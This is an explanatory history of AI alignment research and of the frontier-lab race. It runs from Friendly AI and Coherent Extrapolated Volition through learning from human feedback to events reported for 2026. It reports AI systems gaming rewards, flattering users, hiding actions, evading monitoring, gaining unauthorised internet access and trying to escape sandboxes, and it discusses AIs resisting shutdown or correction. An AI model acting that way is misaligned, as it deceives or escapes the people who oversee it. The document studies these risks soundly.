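The first organised attempt to align a superintelligence grew out of an attempt to build one. Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute began in July 2000 to speed up AI development. In his plan for such an institute, Yudkowsky hoped that politicians would leave the project alone, and he was prepared to oppose or evade laws against AI. If American law made the work too inconvenient, the programmers could move to Australia or, if necessary, to China. By 2024 the organisation had changed its name and was asking governments to halt such work everywhere.

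AI safety started as a side project in September 2000, when Yudkowsky took a break from a paper on how to build an AI to write what he expected to be a short companion piece on making it friendly. He reported in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (2001) that the piece had taken eight months and was more than twice as long as the rest of the paper.

### Friendly AI

Yudkowsky used the name "Friendly AI" for an AI that helps people and doesn't harm them, however intelligent it becomes. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he ruled out any safeguard that works only while the AI is stupid or misinformed, and he assumed that nobody could restrain it by force, so safety had to come from the AI's own goals.

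His design starts with a single final goal, Friendliness. The AI values everything else, including its own improvement, only as far as it expects it to lead to Friendliness. Programmers who want the AI to focus on improving itself should tell it that a more capable Friendly AI will help people more, and must not make self-improvement a second final goal. If that claim turns out to be false, the AI will stop valuing self-improvement.

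If programmers give an AI the wrong fixed final goal, the AI, like the waiting-list AI, has a reason to stop them from changing it. Yudkowsky's solution was for the AI to treat its current goals as its best guess about something the programmers know more about, and to treat what they say as evidence.

He illustrated this with 100,000 possible worlds and an action that is Friendly in 90,000 of them. The programmers would mistakenly call the action unfriendly in only nine of those 90,000. If they would also object in, say, 9,000 of the 10,000 worlds where it is harmful, then an action they object to has about a one in a thousand chance of being Friendly. The AI's own goal then gives it a reason to accept correction.

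Yudkowsky also imagined how this could go wrong. In one of his dialogues, a programmer tells an AI to love its parents, and it decides to turn the universe into copies of him. A second version wants him to be satisfied with its goals, so it plans to rewire his brain to make him satisfied. A third treats his words as evidence of what he would want if he were thinking clearly, and it stops when he objects, but it has already converted the Midwest. Only the fourth version asks him first, because it has learned that asking takes ten seconds and a mistake could be much worse than the delay.

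The AI was also supposed to treat its own code as an imperfect attempt to carry out its makers' intentions, and to rewrite the code if it found a better theory of Friendliness. It would ground its values in what nearly all humans have in common, so that the result wouldn't depend on who built it. Yudkowsky argued that each person's selfishness favours a different person, so selfishness cancels out across humanity while altruism adds up, which he compared to a laser. He called his conclusion "very tentative" and expected it to become more reliable in a year or two, when people would be building research versions of the AI, but nobody ever built one.

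### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

The laser comparison did not specify what the AI should work out about humanity. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A. If the diamond is in box B, giving him box A follows his request but doesn't get him the diamond. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his "volition", because Fred would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was.

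Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV) applies this idea to everyone alive. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had spent longer growing up together. It would then look for wishes that these improved people share. A strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent. Preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about. If the predictions were too chaotic, the AI would call a programmer or shut itself down.

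The AI would first use these wishes to find its own replacement, by working out what code humanity would want to run. Yudkowsky wanted this step because any list of values programmers wrote would make their mistakes permanent. For the same reason, he rejected an AI that grants each person's own wishes. Separate individuals can't redesign the process afterwards, whereas a collective process can still decide to give individuals control.

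Yudkowsky also considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no. But Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by much of the America of 2000, including some of the improvements, so a judge's horror would be hard to interpret. Yudkowsky didn't settle the question. He said in the published text that he had changed his mind about part of the proposal within two days of writing it.

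### Why neither became a usable method

*Creating Friendly AI* assumes a machine with a final goal, subgoals and beliefs that its programmers can identify and edit. The neural networks that became dominant in AI in the following decade consist of millions or billions of numbers, none of them labelled as a goal, so programmers can't find a final goal to turn into a hypothesis.

CEV has a different problem, which is that someone has to solve most of the alignment problem before it can start. In Yudkowsky's account, the AI takes a description of Fred's brain, does "something complicated", and produces Fred's volition. Nearly all the difficulty is in the middle step, which requires an AI that already understands people extremely well and faithfully carries out a very subtle instruction.

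Yudkowsky later became much more cautious. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, which includes a note he added in 2023, describes CEV as running on top of a system that does what its users know they mean, which itself runs on top of a system that learns goals. It recommends that a project give its first AI a simpler, more limited task and leave CEV for its second.

GreaterWrong's *Coherent extrapolated volition* also raises the possibility that human values don't converge at all. Arbital's reply is that an AI should act where people agree and leave them alone where they don't. If nobody wants to die but everyone wants a different pizza, the AI should keep them alive and let them choose their own toppings. This approach works less well when one side thinks that leaving people alone permits a great wrong, as many people on both sides think about abortion or the treatment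 of animals.

Giving extra weight to strong wishes is supposed to help in such cases, but it can also be dangerous. Bostrom had proposed a way of bargaining between rival moral theories in which, if the talks fail, a lottery decides which one gets its way. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that if an AI bargained between people this way, cruel people could have too much power. Suppose one person in a hundred sincerely wants everyone else to be in hell, and hell is a hundred times as bad as heaven is good. If the talks failed, everyone else would face a 99 per cent chance of heaven and a 1 per cent chance of hell. That is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, slightly worse than no future at all, so the 99 per cent would give up almost everything to avoid it. Yudkowsky agreed in his note, and added that anyone who might miss this flaw, perhaps including himself, wasn't reliably clever enough to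 implement CEV. The flaw is in one bargaining rule and doesn't refute CEV, but nobody could safely find such flaws by trial and error.

Some people hoped instead to prove mathematically that an AI would be Friendly. Goertzel warned in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* that such a proof would probably need dramatic advances in several branches of mathematics, as well as a formal definition of Friendliness. The institute ran into the first of these obstacles. In 2004 Yudkowsky had called the problem of keeping a goal intact through self-modification "relatively straightforward" in theory. In 2013 he and Marcello Herreshoff published *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, on a barrier that follows from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. An AI that acts only on proofs has to prove that its successor's proofs can be trusted before it switches the successor on. If the successor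 reasons with the same logic, the AI must in effect prove that its own logic is sound, and no consistent system of this kind can do that.

### From a blog to the universities

The ideas spread much further than the designs. Yudkowsky's essays for *Overcoming Bias* became the core of LessWrong, a forum about clear thinking that he started in 2009, partly to find people who could work on Friendly AI. Some of its readers also belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its members' money and time. One contributor to the forum was Paul Christiano, a student of theoretical computer science, who published a paper on game theory with Yudkowsky and several others in 2014. In 2017 he was the lead author of the paper that adapted learning from human feedback to modern neural networks.

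The institute also dropped the word "singularity" from its name. It sold its old name, web address and the Singularity Summit to Singularity University in December 2012, and renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) the next month.

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, advised against donating to the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI. He argued that developers could build AI as a tool that answers questions and leaves decisions to people, and that a supposedly Friendly agent might be more dangerous. He later came to take the risk seriously, and the foundation he went on to lead, Open Philanthropy, made AI one of its priorities and became the field's main funder. It gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, despite strong reservations about MIRI's research, and $7.7 million in 2020.

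Bostrom did more than anyone to make the subject respectable in universities. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011), a chapter for a Cambridge handbook, discussed the safety of AI that approaches human intelligence alongside near-term problems and the moral status of machines. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (Oxford University Press, 2014) brought together the intelligence explosion, the orthogonality thesis, instrumental convergence and CEV, and readers could take these ideas seriously without joining a movement or looking forward to the singularity. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers to a conference in Puerto Rico, and Elon Musk, who had recommended the book, gave $10 million for research grants. In 2016 Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, opened a research centre at Berkeley with Open Philanthropy as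 its main funder.

Russell's group formalized an idea very similar to Yudkowsky's hypothesis about goals. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues consider a robot that is uncertain whether people will like its plan. Suppose the plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to them and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. On average, acting at once is worth 2, switching itself off is worth 0, and waiting for a person who lets good plans go ahead and switches the robot off otherwise is worth 6. The robot therefore has an incentive to leave the switch working.

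This result depends on the robot's uncertainty and the person's good judgement. A robot that is certain its plan is good has no incentive to wait, even if the plan is bad. Yudkowsky has objected that a machine will eventually learn all it can from people and then stop deferring to them, so its makers still have to design its learning process correctly. He had warned in 2001 that such a machine, if carelessly designed, would end up pursuing the events that change its goals, such as its programmers' approval.

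### Recasting the problem as machine learning

In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four co-authors published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which described safety problems that machine-learning researchers could study straight away. Most of its examples involve a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to, or cover up a mess because it earns points for seeing none. It might try a wet mop on an electrical socket. It might work well in the factory where it trained but behave dangerously in an office. It also can't ask a person to check every action, so it has to learn from occasional supervision. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* argued that researchers could discuss such accidents without invoking superintelligence, and that invoking it might make the discussion needlessly speculative.

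OpenAI soon published a real example of an AI earning points in a way its designers didn't intend. Its researchers had trained the AI to play a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. It found a lagoon where it could circle forever and hit the same targets as they reappeared. It kept crashing and catching fire and never finished the race, but scored about 20 per cent more than human players. The waiting-list AI in Yudkowsky's kind of argument would make the same sort of mistake, but people can watch this one on video and try to fix it.

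The most influential fix came in 2017. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind replaced the hand-written score with people's judgements. The method has three steps, which the researchers repeat:

1. A person watches two short clips of the AI's behaviour and picks the better one.
2. A second network, called a reward model, learns to give the chosen clips higher scores.
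3. The AI trains to get high scores from the reward model.

If R₁ and R₂ are the total scores that the reward model gives the two clips, it predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability

e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

A lead of 2 points therefore means a predicted chance of about 88 per cent that the person will prefer the higher-scoring option. When the person's choices differ from the predictions, training adjusts the reward model's scores. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, without anyone having to define a backflip.

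OpenAI later used learning from human feedback to train language models to follow instructions. In 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The method became a standard part of chatbot training and did more for ordinary users than anything the Singularity Institute had designed.

### Supervising something stronger

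Learning from human feedback teaches a model to produce what people approve of. Approval is a good guide to what benefits people only as long as they can tell it from what merely looks good. This was already a problem in the 2017 experiments, where a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be grasping it.

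Yudkowsky's 2004 paper listed a "reward button", which users press when the AI pleases them, among the goals that would end in disaster. Chatbots have so far shown a much milder form of this problem. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. For the disaster Yudkowsky described, an AI would have to pursue the reward itself and be able to seize control of it. Training on rewards doesn't always produce an AI that pursues them.

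Researchers have looked for ways to supervise a system that has more knowledge than its judge. One is debate, in which two copies of a model argue for different answers and a person decides, on the theory that exposing a lie is easier than defending one. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate with questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges got 88 per cent of the answers right, compared with 60 per cent without help. But the debaters' only advantage was access to the text, whereas a superintelligence might use arguments whose flaws no person could find.

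In 2023, OpenAI tried to imitate the problem more directly. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, its researchers trained a strong model on answers from a much weaker one and measured how much of the gap between the two it closed. If the weak model gets 60 per cent right and the strong one could get 80 per cent when trained on correct answers, a result of 70 per cent closes half the gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on answers from a GPT-2-level model performed close to the level of GPT-3.5. On the task closest to alignment, predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, the strong model usually closed only about a tenth of the gap. The researchers also noted that their strong models had learned from human text that already contained many of the right answers, whereas nobody has written down the answers to questions beyond human ability.

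OpenAI's Superalignment team planned to build an AI that would do alignment research, but the company dissolved the team in 2024. Even if an AI does the research, people still have to judge whether the results are sound. This is now a practical problem, since Claude leads about a quarter of AI research and development at Anthropic, by the company's own count. An AI that proposes a way to make models cheat less can test it against a benchmark, but it is much harder to check a claim that a future model will stay honest when nobody can catch it lying.

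### From research to advocacy

MIRI took little part in the turn to machine learning. It doubted that training a network to behave well would reveal what the network was aiming at. It worked on the theory of ideal reasoners and, from 2017, on a research programme that it mostly kept private. In 2020 it announced that this programme had largely failed. In January 2024 it said that policy and public communication now came first, and that it wanted an international agreement to stop progress towards AI smarter than people. It continued some technical research but no longer expected such research to succeed in time.

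The institute had heard the case for politics as early as 2003, when the computer scientist Bill Hibbard criticised its work on Friendly AI for ignoring the political process, in a message that Yudkowsky quotes in his reply. Hibbard was right that a technical solution would need institutions to support it. MIRI took up politics twenty years later, but it did so because it had no technical solution to offer.

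### How much depends on the belief

Many of the people who started alignment research expected superintelligence and said so, which gives some support to the view that the research makes sense only to people who expect superintelligence soon. But others reached the same problems independently. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people had better be sure that a machine's purpose is the one they really want. In 2000, while Yudkowsky was still planning his seed AI, Russell and Andrew Ng published a method for working out an agent's goals from its behaviour. The singularity movement probably brought money and talented people to these problems years earlier than they would otherwise have come, and it pushed the field towards studying systems more capable than their supervisors.

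*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), by Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, systematically reviews several hundred mostly peer-reviewed papers on AI safety and finds a great deal of work on practical problems in current systems, such as how to resist deliberate attacks and understand what a model is doing. They argue that tying AI safety to human extinction drives away researchers with other motives, misleads the public about what the field does, and gives people who doubt the extinction risk a reason to resist safety measures.

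The review shows that much of the field doesn't need the belief that superintelligent AI is coming, but it can't show how large a share that is, because it covers mainly peer-reviewed papers. It will tend to miss work motivated by superintelligence, which often appears on the Alignment Forum or in company reports. Examining the topics one at a time is more informative.

| Research topic | Value if superintelligence never comes | What the expectation adds |
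|---|---|---|
| Resistance to deliberate attacks | Keeps criminals from misusing models | Fairly little |
| Interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings | Finds faults before a hospital or bank relies on the model | A possible way to detect hidden goals |
| Preventing models from gaming their rewards | Agents finish the job instead of faking it | The same fault becomes harder to correct |
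| Supervising models that outperform their supervisors | Lets people check code and research they couldn't check alone | The main reason for the work |
| Testing whether models deceive their developers | Agents already conceal cheating | A test might fool the testers instead |
| Logic of self-modifying agents | Some mathematical interest | Nearly the whole reason for the work |
| Coherent Extrapolated Volition | Almost none | The whole reason for the work |

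Only the last two topics depend on superintelligence, and neither depends on it arriving soon. A short deadline weakens the case for working on them. Arbital recommends aiming for a simpler, more limited AI than CEV if AGI is twenty years away or less, because there would be too little time to get CEV right. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2028 therefore has reason to work on problems that a sceptic also wants solved, though the two will disagree about how much to spend on them and whether to keep building AI in the meantime.

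A sceptic may still worry that one close-knit group has decided what counts as a good answer. *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes overlapping communities that grew out of effective altruism and the study of existential risk. It argues that their online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions reinforce one another. A student can come across the case for AI safety on a forum, get career advice from people who accept it, take a job that a sympathetic donor pays for, and write papers and forecasts that persuade other students. Members then move into companies, universities and government.

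This is a good reason to discount agreement within the network, because ten forecasts from people who read the same forum and depend on the same few donors aren't ten independent pieces of evidence. It is a weaker reason to doubt the technical results, which outsiders can check. Companies with no interest in effective altruism adopted learning from human feedback because it made their products better. Nobody has a comparable way to check whether that training will still work on a system that can fool the people who rate its outputs.

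## Why people who fear superintelligence try to build it

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI were founded by people who feared what it might do. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta and isn't one of those founders, writes in *The Future is for Everyone* that he doesn't understand why anyone who expects AI to eliminate most jobs and much of humanity's relevance "would rush to build that future". The founders have explained why in blog posts, a charter and emails that came out in court, and their answer has hardly changed since 2015.

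### The Summits and Thiel's money

The Singularity Institute held its Singularity Summits from 2006 with money from PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel and, at first, help from Stanford University. Thiel's foundation also gave the institute about $1.6 million, according to the institute's donor list. The people who met at the Summits mattered more for the history of AI than the talks did.

Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis spoke at the Summit in 2010, the year they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman. Legg was closer to the movement. He has said that a book by Kurzweil convinced him around 2001 that human-level AI had an even chance of arriving by 2028. He titled his doctoral thesis *Machine Super Intelligence*, and the institute's Canadian branch gave him a $10,000 prize. By 2011, he had been running a company that was trying to build AI for about a year. In an interview published on LessWrong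 that year, he named AI as his number one risk for the century, ahead of an engineered pathogen.

The founders needed an investor who could wait a long time for a product. Hassabis, a former chess prodigy, met Thiel at a party at Thiel's house during the Summit and talked to him about chess instead of pitching the company. That won him a proper meeting, and Thiel's firm invested £1.4 million, according to *The New York Times*. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also invested. Yudkowsky's essays had persuaded him of the danger.

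Altman wrote on Twitter in 2023 that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind to find funding, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was probably teasing Yudkowsky, who had spent years warning against such work, but he was in a position to know why he had started OpenAI.

### OpenAI and its offshoots

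In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and he recommended Bostrom's book. In a follow-up post he called on governments to regulate it and said that much would depend on the first such machine. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014. In May 2015 Altman emailed Elon Musk that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

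OpenAI started in December 2015 with $1 billion in pledges from Thiel and other backers. Its founders worried about whether anyone could control a superintelligence, and about who would. In a 2017 email made public through Musk's lawsuit, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, reminded Musk that they had set out to prevent an "AGI dictatorship", which Musk feared Hassabis might create. Sutskever objected for the same reason to terms that would have let Musk control OpenAI. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

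Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI until he and several colleagues left to found Anthropic in 2021. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he joined the field in 2014 hoping that AI would speed up medical research, and soon came to see serious risks in it too. He decided that the risks depended on the choices of the people building the technology, and that a company that chose well could lower the risk from its competitors' AI as well as its own.

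Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million first funding round. He told the news site Semafor in 2023 that it was great to have a company focused on safety, but that starting another AI company was also proliferation.

Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence. To protect its researchers from commercial pressure, the company planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Even so, the founders said they would advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead.

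Meta Superintelligence Labs, which Zuckerberg set up in 2025, uses the movement's vocabulary but shares little of its history. In 2017 he called predictions of AI doom "pretty irresponsible". He describes a personal superintelligence that helps people start businesses and learn new skills, and his early example is an agent that plans recipes for him and his daughter to bake at weekends. Nothing he has published suggests that he built the lab because of Yudkowsky or Bostrom, and competition with OpenAI and Google is enough to explain it.

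Amodei, by contrast, prefers "the AI exponential" to "the singularity", Axios reports, although his reasons for building AI are much closer to the movement's than Zuckerberg's are. So a company's vocabulary is a poor guide to where its ideas came from. Money, meetings and founders' accounts are better evidence, and they show that the movement strongly influenced DeepMind and OpenAI. Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence inherited much of that influence from OpenAI. But Hassabis wanted to build thinking machines long before he met Thiel, and the movement mainly brought him investors and a co-founder who expected success within decades.

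### The argument for building first

The founders' reasoning can be written as an argument:

1. Someone will build superintelligence whatever any one company does.
2. The companies that get there first will shape how it turns out.
3. Careful people will shape it better than careless ones, so they should be at the front.
4. Research on making AI safe needs the most capable models, which are found only at the front.

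In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced his resignation in a thread on X, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* prints in Turkish. He wrote that people at Anthropic understand the risks well but are racing to build superintelligence first because they believe nobody else will act responsibly. He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't taken the risks to heart.

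*Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously*, an essay by a critic who has argued with the company's staff for years, similarly describes Anthropic's leaders as reasonably earnest. It adds that they also assume aligning a superintelligence is probably not that hard. The argument for building it first fails without this assumption, because a careful company gains nothing by arriving first if it can't solve the alignment problem.

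### "If we don't, someone else will"

Anthropic's history shows how little one company can achieve by waiting. It had trained a first version of Claude by the spring of 2022 but chose not to release it, partly to avoid speeding up the field. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race began anyway. Much of the underlying science also developed independently of the singularity movement. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and Google had its own reasons to build on it.

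But every company in the race is "someone else" to the others. OpenAI's founders pointed to Google, and companies founded later could point to OpenAI. Each may be right that it can't stop superintelligence by stepping aside, but all of them together might be able to stop it, or a government might be able to stop them. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Common Dreams says would also pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules were in place.

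Amodei rejects such proposals mainly because of China. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Coxon thinks companies exaggerate the threat from China, and from one another, to justify going faster, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the American lead is large enough to allow considerable caution. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. If Amodei would, he is building because he can't prevent others from doing so; if not, he wants superintelligence for its own sake, and China is a secondary reason. Amodei's essay suggests that both reasons matter to him, since he also cites AI's benefits and his belief that people can build it safely.

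### Leading by example

In 2015 Altman thought the first superhuman machine might determine the future by itself. The leading companies now have similar capabilities, so being first may matter less than he expected. Amodei's version of the argument doesn't require a single winner. In what he calls the "Race to the Top", a company adopts a safety practice, and competition for staff and customers pushes the others to copy it.

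Amodei says that when a candidate chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but notes that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise the practice whether or not it influenced them, so the other companies may learn less than they think.

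Companies do appear to copy one another. Anthropic published rules in September 2023 for what it would do as its models became more dangerous, and within eight months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their own. But such rules are easy to publish, and copying can also spread bad practice, because a company that sees a careful competitor weaken its rules has less reason to keep its own.

Critics also charge that each new careful company speeds up the race. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that superintelligence carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe if an ordinary company builds it first, and 12 per cent if a careful one does. A careful newcomer with a one-in-four chance of winning lowers the overall risk from 20 to 18 per cent. But if its arrival makes everyone hurry, and that adds more than two percentage points to the risk whoever wins, the world would be safer without it. A second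 careful newcomer would do less good than the first, because it would take some of its chance of winning from the first, but it would still add to the hurry.

Amodei would reply that the careful company's example also makes its competitors safer. If it cut the risk at the ordinary companies by three percentage points, the overall risk would fall by another 2.25 points, enough to offset a fair amount of the risk from hurrying. Nobody has measured either effect. Amodei admits that a leading company "accelerates the field" and that his strategy works better for a leader, although it works to some extent for a company further behind. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to lead, since a company in second place could set the same example.

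OpenAI looks bad here, because its founders wanted a counterweight to Google, but the success of ChatGPT led Google's managers to declare a "code red" and rush out a competitor. Anthropic is harder to judge, because the race was already under way when it released its first product. But its models have since been among the most capable, so it can't claim to be following the pace that others set.

### Studying the models that frighten people

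The claim that safety research needs frontier models has become more plausible. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models then couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive anyone in a significant way. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 can cheat, hide what they are doing and break into computers, so researchers can study these behaviours directly.

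This is a good reason to have access to strong models, but a weaker reason to build stronger ones. If today's models are, as Amodei says, an "almost endless gold mine" of insight, researchers could study them for years without training another. Some useful methods also didn't need the strongest model of their day. Learning from human feedback, for example, began with simulated robots and video games.

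Outsiders can do some of the research too, but the companies decide what they may see. METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Mowshowitz says neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given its evaluators the full "employee-like access" it promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

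### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

The argument assumes that careful people stay careful once they are in a race. In its 2023 rules, Anthropic pledged to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up, but it removed the pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

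The argument for building first is that if a careful company stops while others continue, it loses its influence over the result, and the others are no safer. But the same reasoning justifies giving up any safeguard that would make the company lose its lead. The temptation to do so is greatest when competitors are close behind, which is also when everyone is most likely to make mistakes. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would find that out.

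In June Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development. OpenAI had argued the day before that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must decide the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Both statements leave the decision to slow down partly to others.

### Pauses, a resignation and an accord

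The break-in at Hugging Face in July led the companies to pause some of their work. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned run until the 28th, as it recounts in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended some riskier training for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

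Coxon resigned on 8 September. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached about 100 million people. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly, and that people developing AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" by the end of the decade. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, he added that this was "not a marketing stunt" and that many executives and senior researchers express more fear in private than in the press. Prospect reports that Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

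Coxon gave up money by leaving Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have begun to vest. But he told Axios that he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to beat a competitor. His complaint was about what would happen later. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said in the interview that Mills (2026) published in *Scoop*. His account is therefore strong evidence of what researchers believe, though not of any misconduct.

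Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* four days after Coxon's resignation. Its title echoes "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter to which the essay links. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. He also feared that within six to twelve months a swarm like the one at Hugging Face might be able to take over the whole internet. He proposed three steps:

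- outside evaluators with ongoing access inside each company;
- common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democracies;
- an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments, above all China's.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and OpenAI soon promised to match it. The second step may break antitrust law because it involves competitors agreeing to slow down. Amodei wants governments to grant limited exemptions for cooperation on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*.

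Later that month one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and the company paused the training of its most capable models. Teams of its agents then tried to break out of their restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, eleven days after the incident, though it didn't announce this until 23 October.

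On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety, but nobody can enforce this in court. The Associated Press called the arrangement self-policing in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord advances Amodei's plan by recommending that the whole industry take steps similar to his embedded evaluators, but it doesn't require anyone to slow down.

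### Six weeks and fourteen days

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in a listing. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company would delay pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety and security work, and that more than a hundred other employees were following. Smaller research projects continued and would make up for some of the delay.

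The newsletter Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that no outsider knew the original date, so none can check whether it moved. The author still believes it did. By this account, Anthropic had already told investors in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, about a delay of more than a month. The company's new models also reached customers on schedule. Its shares rose about 7 per cent on the day of the announcement, though index funds had to buy them that day for an unrelated reason.

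Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. He wants a law requiring every company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. If such a model arrived every four months, the 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by at most about 12 per cent, and the legal minimum by at most 50 to 75 per cent. The real slowdown would be smaller, since researchers could keep working with older models. Anthropic is therefore committing to a much milder limit on its own than it would accept if its competitors were bound by the same rule.

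A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The limits would rise as safety methods improved. They write that people might lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if they couldn't understand it. OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*.

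OpenAI proposes to measure progress towards these limits using tests that include perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty about the next word is, on average, equivalent to a choice between ten equally likely words, so lower is better. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI hasn't said where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's perplexity figures. Amodei's proposal is firmer on oversight because public agencies or licensed testers could block a model's training or release.

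According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI says that its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its competitors follow comparable standards. This describes the problem fairly, and it supports a law more than a voluntary standard.

Meta has called for restraint too. Zuckerberg has asked labs to put customers ahead of self-improving AI when allocating computing power. In a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), Wang says this request applies to Meta as well and that Meta delayed its Muse model for months over safety. But when Meta released a stronger model, Muse Wonder, in October, Zuckerberg said the company was already working on the next one and that development would probably go "quite a bit faster from here",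 according to The Irish Times' *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta has reached AI ‘frontier’* (2026). He thought each lab should be responsible for the safety of its own models.

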